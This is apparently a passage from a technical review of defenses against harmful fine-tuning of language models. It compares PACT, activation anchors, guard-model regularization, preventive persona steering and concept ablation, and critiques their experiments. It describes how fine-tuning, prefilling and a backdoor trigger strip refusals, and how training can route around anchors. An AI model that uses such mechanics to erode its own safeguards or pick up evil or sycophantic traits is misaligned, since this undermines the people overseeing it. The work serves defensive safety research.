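A strong constraint on every token was safest, but it left the model almost unable to do mathematics. Concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens kept most of the safety and still let the model learn most of the task.

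Part of the benefit comes from warming up the learning rate. Because the loss doesn't restrain the model at r_t = 1, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, attack success after identity shifting was 69.6% instead of 8.1%. On harmless data, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the benefit. After training on dialogue summaries, attack success was 23.4% with the ordinary loss, 3.8% with the ordinary loss and a warm-up, and 3.2% with the new loss and a warm-up. An honest developer might therefore get most of this protection from the warm-up alone. After training on harmful examples, attack success stayed at 89.4% with the warm-up alone.

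### Constraining safety tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, published a method in March that selects words instead of positions. They call it PACT. To find the words, they let the starting model answer a set of harmful prompts in full. At every position they subtract the pretrained model's probability for each token v from the starting model's, and then average over positions and prompts:

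d(v) = average of [p_start(v) − p_pretrained(v)]

The 50 tokens with the highest d(v) become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. The procedure makes no comparison with harmless prompts, so some of these tokens may reflect an assistant's general style more than its caution.

To test whether the safety tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed those tokens' scores in the pretrained Qwen model. Raising the scores cut attack success on harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens resulted in 35.0%. Banning the safety tokens increased attack success only to 41.5%. The boost multiplied each token's odds against an ordinary token by about 150. A boost that large could also produce garbled replies that a judge would count as safe.

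During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty that covers only the safety tokens. To set the target, it multiplies the starting model's probability for each safety token by d(v) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It doesn't apply d(v) to the model in training, so the target differs from the starting model's own probabilities. For example, if two safety tokens are equally likely and have d(v) of 0.3 and 0.1, the target is 0.75 and 0.25, and an unchanged model has a penalty of 0.13. PACT therefore pushes the model towards its strongest refusal words. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B ended up safer than it began, with attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, falling from 9.5% to 0.

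The anchor itself also becomes unsafe on harmful training examples, because the starting model has to predict each token after harmful text that it would not have written, and the prefilling results above show that it often continues such text. Wang and colleagues therefore blend in a second prediction, which the starting model makes from the reply so far, without the prompt. This prediction gets more weight when the model being trained spreads its probability over many safety tokens instead of favouring a few, and the blending fades at later positions.

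This change of reference reduced attack success more than the choice of tokens did. On AG News with 10% contamination, attack success on HarmBench was 73.0% with a KL penalty on the full vocabulary, 69.0% with the penalty restricted to safety tokens, and 51.5% with those tokens weighted by d(v). Adding the prediction without the prompt lowered it to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues added the parts one after another, so their experiment can't show how a full-vocabulary penalty would do with the same reference.

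Their main comparison fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The table gives task accuracy followed by attack success on HarmBench.

| Accuracy / attack success (%) | GSM8K | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.6 / 7.0 | 87.2 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 |
| Undefended | 81.7 / 94.5 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 / 48.0 | 95.4 / 93.5 | 89.1 / 70.5 |
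| Constraint on the opening | 56.0 / 80.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 / 29.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

PACT was the safest method on all three tasks, but it was still much less safe than the starting model. The result was closer against SafeGrad on Llama 3.1 8B and AG News. PACT's attack success rate was 1.0% on HarmBench, compared with 9.0% for SafeGrad, but 2.6% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, compared with 1.3% for SafeGrad. PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

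The constraint on the opening did far worse here than in Qi and colleagues' tests, possibly in part because training ran longer. Qi and colleagues' attack with 100 harmful examples lasted at most 50 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues' settings imply about 7,500. A loss that only slows learning protects less the longer training runs.

### When the answer is only a few tokens long

A classifier's whole answer may fit inside the first five tokens, so the constraint falls on what the model has to learn. How much this limits learning depends on the probability the starting model gives the answer. With β_t at 2, the weight drops below 1% once a token's probability has risen about 14-fold. A label that starts at 0.3 can't rise that much. But suppose a bank wants complaints sorted into internal codes of several tokens, and the second token of a code starts at 0.001. Learning would almost stall once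 that token's probability reached 0.014. The first token has a β_t of only 0.5, so the model would keep learning it, which makes a one-token label less of a problem than a code of three or four tokens.

Constraining the opening of the output lowered accuracy moderately on tasks with short answers. On SST-2 and AG News, where the answers are just labels, accuracy was 3.6 and 0.6 points lower than with undefended fine-tuning. These are easy cases, since the starting model already scored above 80% on both and the labels are ordinary words. The loss was much larger on GSM8K, whose answers are long, and the model learned nothing measurable. Perhaps the opening words also set the style of a worked solution, so keeping them close to the starting model's kept the model in its old format. This effect can't be general, because Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy on GSM8K under the same constraint.

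PACT constrains label words only if they are among the 50 safety tokens. It still lowered scores by 3.1 points on SST-2, and by 2.3 points on AG News when the data contained nothing harmful. In that AG News run, ordinary fine-tuning had raised attack success on HarmBench only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so an honest developer would have lost those 2.3 points for very little added safety. The difficulty should be greatest for tasks whose correct answers are refusal words, such as training a model to stop declining a class of legitimate medical questions.

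### Does the disposition survive, or only its opening words?

Starting a response with refusal words isn't enough to make a model refuse once harmful training has changed what it writes after them. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples or ten identity-shifting ones, then supplied the start of a refusal and let the model finish. Supplying 50 tokens of refusal reduced the rate of unsafe content by only about half. Guo and colleagues had found that starting with "I'm sorry" restored nearly all refusals, but in a model whose safety had been weakened by fine-tuning on harmless data.

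GPT-4 judged complete replies in Qi and colleagues' tests, so an attack success rate of 4.6% means that the defended model seldom apologized and then complied. Wang and colleagues tried to provoke this failure by putting "I'm sorry, I can't help you" in front of adversarial training examples whose later text could still turn harmful. With PACT, attack success on HarmBench rose from 1.5% to 5.5%, compared with 95% for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues conclude that PACT's protection does not simply weaken once refusal words have appeared.

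Qi and colleagues are more cautious about their own method, writing that it may not be a perfect defense and could fail against attacks designed around it. They present its success mainly as further evidence that current safety training is shallow. They prefer to train models to recover, using examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. This training cut the success rate of attacks that prefill 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. It helped much less against later fine-tuning on harmful examples, where attack success was still 55.2%. Adding the constraint on the opening tokens lowered that to 5.2%, no better than the constraint alone.

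All of these tests measure refusals, which have a recognisable vocabulary and a fixed place in the reply. Honesty has no such markers, since a false answer can begin with the same five tokens as a true one and contain none of the 50 safety tokens. A developer who cares about honesty therefore has more reason to use a penalty on the full vocabulary, and to compute it on prompts where the model might give a misleading answer.

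## Can internal activations be tied to those of the starting model?

An activation anchor runs the same prompt through the old and new models and penalizes the distance between their internal vectors. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, designed the best-known version, LDIFS, for image models. Its loss is

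total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ_start(x)‖²

Here x is a training example, and Φ(x) is the vector formed by scaling the activations at each of five points in the network to length 1 and then joining them. Mukhoti and colleagues preferred penalizing changes in activations to penalizing changes in weights because two very different sets of weights can compute nearly the same function.

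One experiment fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on satellite photographs. To measure what else CLIP could still recognise, it then trained a simple new classifier on the model's activations for each of eight other image datasets. Average accuracy on those datasets fell by 3.75 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.85 with a penalty on weight changes, but rose by 1.32 with LDIFS, which penalises changes in activations. All three models scored above 98% on the satellite photographs. LDIFS applied its penalty only to activations on those photographs, yet it also kept activations on other images close to their old values.

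The method did not carry over well to safety. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to language models at every token position and found almost no effect on emergent misalignment at any strength they tried.

### Why a uniform penalty misses safety

A squared-distance penalty weights every coordinate of an activation equally. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first for topic and the second for danger, and the model refuses whenever the second is above 0.5. A harmful prompt's activation starts at (1, 1). If training moves it to (4, 1), the penalty is 9 and the model still refuses. If training moves it to (1, 0), the penalty is 1 and the model stops refusing. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so a change that ends refusals can be a tiny part of the total distance.

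Like a KL penalty on task data, LDIFS restrains changes on harmful prompts only indirectly. Penalizing those changes directly may not be enough either. In a stress test described in a later section, Lu and colleagues restored harmful behaviour while penalizing activation changes on the harmful examples themselves.

A defender can limit anchoring to activations on harmful prompts, at one layer, or along selected directions, such as the persona directions in the next section.

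### Anchoring the last state

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), the method that Lu and colleagues propose, restricts both the prompts and the layer:

1. Choose a few harmful prompts, eight by default.
2. Run each one through the starting model and store h_start, the last layer's activation at the final token of the prompt.
3. At every training step, run the same prompts through the current model and penalize any movement away from the stored activations.

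The loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × average over the prompts of ‖h − h_start‖²

with λ = 50 by default. The last layer is special because the model computes the score of each possible next token t directly from it:

score(t) = h · w_t

where w_t is a vector belonging to that token, which stays frozen. Suppose "Sorry" has the vector (1, 0), "Sure" has (0, 1), and h is (3, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, which give "Sorry" a probability of 0.88. As long as h stays at (3, 1), that probability can't change, whatever happens to the weights in earlier layers. Reversing the preference by moving h to (1, 3) would add 8 to the squared distance, and λ multiplies that by 50.

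Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for 20 passes over 1,000 film-review examples, a tenth of them harmful. SBR lowered the harmful score from 67.8% without a defense to 5.8%, while task accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.2%. With 30% harmful examples, SBR lowered the harmful score from 74.3% to 7.3%. In a backdoor attack, it lowered the harmful score with the trigger word present from 65.7% to 4.7%, although none of the anchor prompts contained the trigger.

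The harmful score depended heavily on which layer was anchored. With the anchor at layer 2, it was 76.8%, higher than with no defense. It declined gradually as the anchor moved to later layers, reaching 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer.

Lu and colleagues explain this by residual connections, which make each layer add its result to the activation it received instead of replacing it. If f₃₁ and f₃₂ are what the last two layers add, then

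final state = state after layer 30 + f₃₁ + f₃₂

Suppose the state after layer 30 gives "Sorry" a lead of 3 points over "Sure", and each of the last two layers adds another point. An anchor at layer 30 preserves the 3-point lead, but training can change each later layer's contribution from 1 to −2. The total lead then falls from 5 to −1, and the model begins its response with "Sure" even though the anchored activation hasn't changed.

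Any trainable layers after the anchor could undo its effect, but residual connections make this easier because every layer adds its output directly to the final state. Scale may also explain part of the pattern. Activations in models with residual connections usually grow with depth, so the same λ would restrain an early layer less.

The explanation may also apply to LDIFS in language models. One of the models Kaczér and colleagues used, Qwen2.5 7B, has 28 layers, so anchoring every fifth layer can leave the last few free. Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite in image models, where anchoring only the last layer worked much worse than anchoring several. They wanted to preserve as much information as possible for new classifiers, whereas SBR is meant to preserve one response to one kind of prompt.

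The number of anchor prompts hardly mattered. A single prompt lowered the harmful score to about 6% across three random draws. Eight prompts gave slightly better task accuracy and made training 7% slower, while sixteen or more made it 18% to 39% slower for little benefit. Penalty strength mattered more. The harmful score stayed high at λ = 5 or less. It was 5.8% at λ = 50, 7.2% at λ = 100 and 4.1% at λ = 200, but accuracy had fallen to 92.9% at λ = 200.

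### How far the anchor's protection reaches

Lu and colleagues argue that earlier defenses fail because a network has so many weights that training can always get around a constraint. The same argument applies to SBR, which fixes the final state on eight prompts. A network with billions of weights could in principle keep those eight states unchanged while learning to answer every other harmful request. This didn't happen in their tests, so the protection depends on the states for similar prompts changing together during training.

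In the starting model, the average squared distance between final states and one anchor was about 2.5 for 100 unseen harmful prompts and 6.8 for 100 film-review prompts. They take this as a sign that refusals share a small region of activation space, which the anchor holds in place.

A simpler reading is that the final state mainly encodes the next token. Most refusals begin with the same word or two, so their final states should be close together and differ from those of film-review prompts, which call for a label. Harmless questions that mention weapons or poisons would be a harder test. The film-review prompts do show that the anchor does not interfere with ordinary tasks. The method did not hurt general instruction-following either, with a win rate on AlpacaEval of 45.8%, compared with 43.9% without a defense.

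On this reading, SBR is also close to the output anchors in the previous section, because fixing the final state fixes the probability of every possible first token. SafeGrad, which uses a KL penalty on harmful prompts, needed about as many of these prompts as SBR. Applying a KL penalty to only the first token of the same eight replies would show whether anchoring the activation adds anything.

The anchor directly fixes only the first token of the reply. Later tokens can't use the anchored state itself, because they take information from the inputs to each layer, and the anchored state is the last layer's output. It affects them only through the first token chosen. If that token is "I", the reply can continue with "can't help with that" or "'d suggest starting with", and the loss does not directly constrain which.

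So SBR depends on the model continuing a refusal once it has begun. The evidence in the previous section was mixed. The pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested usually completed a refusal when given a full opening phrase, but the harmfully trained models that Leong and colleagues tested often did not. A reply that starts badly may also get little correction later, a weakness that *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) confirms.

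SBR's test results suggest that refusals did continue, since the classifier judged whole responses and found only about 6% harmful. The penalty may have achieved this by restraining weights that all positions share. The case was also milder than the one Leong and colleagues studied, because the anchor was active throughout training and only a tenth of the data was harmful.

A direct test would be to give the protected model the first few words of a harmful answer and see whether it recovers as often as the starting model does. Lu and colleagues say that SBR isn't designed to stop jailbreaks that don't change the weights, but this test would show how much safety remains beyond the first word. The result matters most for models that reason before they reply, such as the one in *ShallowDefend*, where an anchor on the last prompt token would constrain only how the written assessment begins.

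### Constraining weights and activations together

In April 2026, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argued that a defender has to constrain weights and activations at the same time. They start from a single layer that receives an activation h and computes f(Wh), where f is a simple function applied to each entry. For small changes,

change in output ≈ f′(Wh) × (WΔh + ΔWh)

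with the multiplication by f′ done entry by entry. The first term in the brackets comes from a changed activation and the second from a changed weight. For example, suppose W is 2, h is 3, and f changes nothing, so the output is 6. If the weight stays at 2 but the activation rises to 4, the output rises by 2. If the activation stays at 3 but the weight rises to 2.5, it rises by 1.5. Holding either one still therefore leaves the other free to change the output.

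The argument against constraining weights alone is weaker for a whole network than for one layer. The prompt is the same before and after fine-tuning, so the activation entering a layer can change only if weights in an earlier layer have changed. Freezing every weight would therefore preserve every activation. Constraining weights alone is insufficient only when the constraint leaves some weights, or some directions in weight space, free to change. An activation constraint covers only the prompts on which the defender measures activations.

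Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC) leaves many weights free, so its weight constraint and activation constraint are both useful. Like GuardSpace, the weight constraint keeps updates away from the input directions that harmful prompts use, but it does so by projecting each gradient. It applies only to the last feed-forward matrix in each layer, so training can still change the attention weights.

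Projecting the gradient may be flawed because Peng and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales every entry separately. In the earlier example with the harmful activation (0.6, 0.8), projection left the row (0.8, −0.6), which adds nothing to the output on that activation. AdamW's first step would turn this row into a multiple of (1, −1), which changes the output by the same multiple of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Projecting the optimizer's finished step would avoid the problem.

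The activation part addresses the weakness of a uniform penalty by penalizing changes only in selected features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and can approximately reconstruct the activation from that list. Peng and colleagues trained one on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refused. They selected 100 features tied to safety and added a penalty on any change in those features when the model reads harmful prompts.

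For the main tests, they fine-tuned all the weights of four models on 5,000 harmless examples per task. Llama-2-7B's harmful score, averaged over film reviews, news stories and school mathematics, was 52.5% without a defense, 18.9% with AsFT and 10.8% with CWAC. In further runs, they tested the two constraints separately. The table gives harmful scores averaged over the same three tasks, recomputed from the individual scores because two of the published averages don't match them.

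| Average harmful score (%) | Undefended | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Either constraint alone removed at least half of the harm, and the weight constraint accounted for most of the reduction. Adding the activation constraint helped clearly on Llama-3 and Gemma but only slightly on Llama-2. It made Mistral less safe on all three tasks, though average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 86.2%. The claim that neither constraint suffices alone is therefore too strong, at least for these models.

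The accuracy figures also call for some caution, because undefended Llama-2-7B solved 70.8% of the GSM8K problems here, compared with about 41% in the experiments of Kim and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues. The comparison also leaves out GuardSpace, whose weight constraint is the most similar.

CWAC's protection weakened under harder conditions. When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on film reviews, CWAC's harmful score was 10.5% at 5% contamination and 30.8% at 50%, compared with 38.5% and 45.8% for AsFT. Raising the learning rate to 0.0001, five times the default, increased CWAC's harmful score to 68%. Training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours on one data-center GPU, but a provider needs to train it only once per model, and each later fine-tuning run takes less than 10% longer.

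### Guard models that lose their own boundary

Developers also fine-tune guard models, classifiers that screen prompts for danger before they reach an AI agent. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (May 2026) tested three of them: IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 and the open-source WildGuard. They trained each with LoRA for three passes over 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

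They measured behaviour by searching the replies to 20 harmful prompts for refusal phrases. They also measured the distance between the average last-layer activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This distance should shrink if a guard stops distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
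| Granite Guardian, distance | 12.19 | 0.00 | 11.36 |
| LlamaGuard-3, refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3, distance | 12.34 | 9.97 | 11.25 |
| WildGuard, refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| WildGuard, distance | 11.03 | 7.94 | 8.64 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions, which fine-tuning overwrites. Their main support is the Granite result, which looks suspicious. After fine-tuning, the distance and the similarity between old and new activations were both exactly zero, and all the replies were incoherent or off-topic. A run that failed numerically and produced all-zero activations would give the same measurements. Repeating the run with a different random seed would help rule that out.

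The refusal rates are also hard to interpret. Guard models normally answer with a label such as "unsafe" rather than an apology, which would explain why LlamaGuard-3 "refused" only 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and more afterwards. With 20 prompts, each reply also changes the refusal rate by 5 percentage points.

The remedy, Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, anchors activations in selected directions. For each of several layers, it takes 80 harmful and harmless prompts and uses singular value decomposition to find 32 directions, giving extra weight to the one that separates the two groups. If the rows of U are these directions, the penalty for a layer is

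average of ‖F ⊙ U(h − h_start)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and F gives each direction its own weight. Hossain and colleagues describe F as Fisher information, which would measure how strongly the output depends on each direction. Their formula instead averages the squared activation along it, so F favours directions where activations are large, whether or not the output is sensitive to them.

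The penalty's strength λ also changes every 20 steps, rising if the task and safety gradients conflict and falling if they agree. But smoothing limits each change to 2.5%, and the runs lasted fewer than 200 optimizer steps, so λ could grow by only about a quarter if the 20-step interval counts optimizer steps. In that case, most of the effect must come from the anchor itself, which includes the last layer, the one that mattered in SBR.

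The best evidence for the penalty comes from tests of WildGuard on four larger sets of harmful requests, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. Attack success was 9.2% for the starting model, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Hossain and colleagues attribute the improvement to a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. However, the average movement along the protected directions in the last layer hardly changed, from 17.21 without the penalty to 17.17 with it, so it is unclear how the penalty produced such a large gain. All of these behavioural tests used harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would score perfectly. Measuring how often each guard blocks harmless requests, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether the boundary had become sharper.

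## How does steering toward a bad trait during training prevent it?

Most of the anchors described so far penalize or block changes to a model. Preventive steering instead supplies the unwanted change while the model trains, so the weights don't have to produce it. A developer who expects some data to make a model sycophantic adds a sycophancy vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and several independent teams have examined it since.

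### Computing a persona direction

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair brings out a trait and the other suppresses it. The model that the developer wants to protect then answers questions under both prompts. For each answer, the developer averages the activations at a chosen layer over all of the answer's tokens. The persona direction is

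v = average over answers with the trait − average over answers without it

If evil answers average (3, 1) and normal answers average (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). The second coordinate cancels because it is the same in both averages.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, generated the normal answers with an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt. A second model scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100, and they kept a pair of answers only if the evil prompt's answer scored at least 50 and the normal prompt's answer scored less.

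The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, so v may contain more than the trait. Evil answers might also be blunter or more compliant. Nadaf rules out differences in wording by having the model read the same answer under both prompts.

Developers can also add v at inference, when the finished model is answering users. In Lambert's illustration, a model steered toward evil at a strength of 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content. Subtracting v at inference suppresses the trait. Preventive steering instead adds v, and only during training.

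### Why the weights learn less of the trait

Grant and colleagues replace the activation h after one layer with

h + εv

at every token, where ε is the steering strength. The vector stays fixed while the weights train.

Suppose a single coordinate h measures the trait. It starts at 0, and the training data are easiest to predict when it reaches 4. If steering adds an amount s, the loss might be

½(h + s − 4)²

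Training lowers this loss until h, the amount of the trait the weights learn, equals 4 − s, where s is the amount steering supplies. Without steering, the weights learn 4. If steering supplies 3, they learn only 1, which remains after the developer removes the steering vector. If steering supplies 5, they learn −1, so the finished model shows less of the trait than the starting model did.

Preventive steering is therefore an unusual anchor, because nothing holds the coordinate at its starting value. The coordinate ends at that value only if the developer supplies exactly 4. If the data didn't teach the trait at all, supplying 3 would leave the weights at −3.

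Grant and colleagues measured something similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 4,681 evil answers. Before training, they computed the cosine between the evil direction and the direction in which the loss would push the activations. It was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 at ε = 2, so steering reversed the push along the evil direction, as in the example when s passes 4. By the end of training, the cosine with the vector present had shrunk to −0.004, as expected once the weights have compensated. With the vector removed, the steered model's activations were 7.0 units lower along the evil direction than before training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised them by 5.7 units.

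The behaviour also changed, with an evil score (on a scale from 0 to 100) of about 92 after ordinary fine-tuning, 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. Steering could also reduce a trait that a model already had. After further training on the same data, an already evil model scored 61 points lower with steering than without.

In the example, the weights learn none of the trait when the push changes sign. In the real model, the push changed sign between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.75, but the model still scored 63.3 at ε = 1. Some of the trait must therefore reach the weights through directions other than that one coordinate.

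In a further experiment without steering, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along the evil direction, and the evil score barely changed (89.6 instead of 90.0). When they forced that part to point away from the trait, the score fell to 0.5. Forcing it toward the trait on normal data raised the score from 0 to 97.7 but also made replies much less coherent. The direction can therefore control the trait, but the model can also learn the trait in other ways.

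A common explanation, that the vector "explains away" the bad data, may be adequate at low steering strengths, but it can't explain the stronger protection at higher ones. On this explanation, the vector makes the data easier to predict and leaves less to learn, which should lower the loss. Grant and colleagues found a lower loss only up to about ε = 1, with the minimum at 0.75. At ε = 2, the average loss per token was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without steering, yet the protection was better. In the example, too, supplying 5 overshoots the 4 needed to fit the data, and this overshoot pushes the weights below zero.

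Another possibility is that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present. If so, any vector could serve as the cue, but a random vector of the same length left 98% of the undefended evil score and a sycophancy vector left 95%, so the content of the vector matters. The behaviour still depends somewhat on context, however. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt at test time, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared. A low score under one prompt could therefore hide behaviour that returns under another.

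### Learning facts without learning to make them up

A defense can safely block all learning from a dataset of evil answers, because nobody wants a model to learn from it. A harder test uses data that teach something useful but have an unwanted side effect. In September 2025, Chen and Arditi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after the model's training data ended, each rewritten as 20 questions and answers. They worried that a model can't distinguish a true fact it has never seen from an invented one, so training on new facts might make it more likely to invent others.

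Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. Chen and Arditi tested two ways of steering the hallucination score back to its starting level of about 20 out of 100. Preventive steering needed a strength of 1.25 and left accuracy at 79%, keeping about five-sixths of the accuracy gain. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model at inference needed a strength of 2.0 and left accuracy at 37%, keeping about a third of the gain.

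The loss of 14 points matters to a developer who wants to teach a model facts. However, preventive steering preserved scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, while steering at inference reduced them. This is likely because subtracting a vector at inference disturbs every answer, including those that depend on newly learned facts, whereas a model trained with preventive steering adapts to the vector throughout training and then runs without it.

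Chen and Arditi also tried the method on two datasets that don't cause the unwanted traits. One contained correct medical answers, and the other contained answers the model itself had generated. The evil score started near zero and stayed there. The sycophancy and hallucination scores started above zero, and steering lowered them almost to zero. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

These results are reassuring about general ability, but they also show the overshoot from the one-coordinate example. The model ended with less sycophancy and hallucination than it started with. Most developers would welcome that, though the same overshoot could be a fault for a trait where the right amount isn't zero, such as deference to a user's wishes.

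### What happens to refusals

MMLU has no harmful requests, so it can't measure whether steering changes refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on sycophancy data and on hallucination data, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. They evaluated each resulting model on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe requests in XSTest, which was designed to test for exaggerated caution. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%.

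| | HarmBench attack success, unsteered | At strength 3 | Trait score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

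Hallucination steering lowered attack success by 39 to 85 points, but most of the hallucination remained. Most of the safety gain came at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, where every model's hallucination score was still above 96%. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects on HarmBench, improving some results and worsening others.

The three benchmarks often disagreed. On Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy steering lowered the StrongREJECT score from 67% to 61% and left the HarmBench result unchanged, but raised compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Hallucination steering reduced HarmBench attack success almost to zero on both Qwen models, while compliance on XSTest levelled off at 25% to 43%.

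Fine-tuning on the hallucination data damaged refusals far more than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data did, as the unsteered column shows. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mainly counteracted this damage, which probably explains much of the apparent safety gain. Each point in the audit is a single run without a confidence interval, so the smaller differences could be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points are less likely to be noise, since they recur on three models. The audit also didn't test harmless requests, so some of the gain could have come from refusing too much.

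One explanation for the link is that the hallucination vector overlaps with a direction for refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found such overlaps for steering at inference in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In five of six models, a vector's cosine with this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much adding the vector changed the success of a simple jailbreak. The sycophancy vector pointed away from refusal, so adding it made jailbreaks more successful.

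Preventive steering should reverse the effect. A vector that points away from refusal pushes the model toward compliance during training, so the weights should end up favoring refusal. This fits the hallucination results if the hallucination vector points away from refusal, which is plausible because a model that doesn't invent an answer often declines to give one. It fits the sycophancy results less well, since the sycophancy vector should then have strengthened refusals throughout. Tang and colleagues don't report how much their own vectors overlap with refusal.

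A developer could remove the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction by projecting that direction out of the vector before training. Li and colleagues found that this correction reduced the side effects of steering at inference. Repeating the audit with corrected vectors would test whether the overlap explains the original results.

Steering had only a weak effect on hallucination in the audit, but it brought hallucination back to its starting level in the experiment on new facts. Two differences may explain this. Chen and Arditi steered every layer in the new-facts experiment, while Tang and colleagues steered only one in the audit. The audit's training answers also displayed hallucination directly, whereas in the new-facts experiment it was only a side effect of learning facts. Grant and colleagues, who also steered one layer and trained on answers full of hallucination, got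 a result like the audit's, with the hallucination score falling only from 99.3 to 86.0.

### Removing a direction instead of adding it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the unwanted directions out of the activations during training. With those directions as the columns of Q, as in the earlier projections, training replaces the activation h with

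h − QQᵀh

As with preventive steering, the developer switches this off after training. In the one-coordinate example, it sets the coordinate to 0 regardless of the weights. The loss stays at ½(0 − 4)² = 8 for any value of h, so training doesn't push h in either direction. The developer doesn't have to choose a steering strength.

To find the directions, Casademunt and colleagues compare a model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. They split the differences into main components, and a person reads the texts that activate each component most strongly and selects the components that represent the unwanted concept. Features from a sparse autoencoder can replace the components. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that this requires a new autoencoder and human interpretation for every model. Using components avoids the autoencoder, and *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché,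 Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human reader with a language model.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises the original results, in which CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B.

CAFT changes the activations, which can alter what the model still has to learn, much as steering does. It also blocks gradients along the removed directions. Its developers later tested these effects separately on the same two models. Changing the activations while letting gradients through worked almost as well as the full method on one model, but did nothing on the other. On the second model, blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit.

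Why the models differ is unknown. One conjecture is that setting a coordinate to zero sometimes amounts to steering toward the bad trait. If a model's coordinate starts at −2, setting it to 0 adds 2, so the weights have less to learn. If it starts at 2, setting it to 0 steers away from the trait, and any protection can come only from the blocked gradients.

Blocking gradients isn't always enough, either. When Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient along the evil direction, their model became just as evil. This might be because they removed a single direction at each layer, or because their training answers were openly malicious, whereas insecure code contains no explicit statement of intent.

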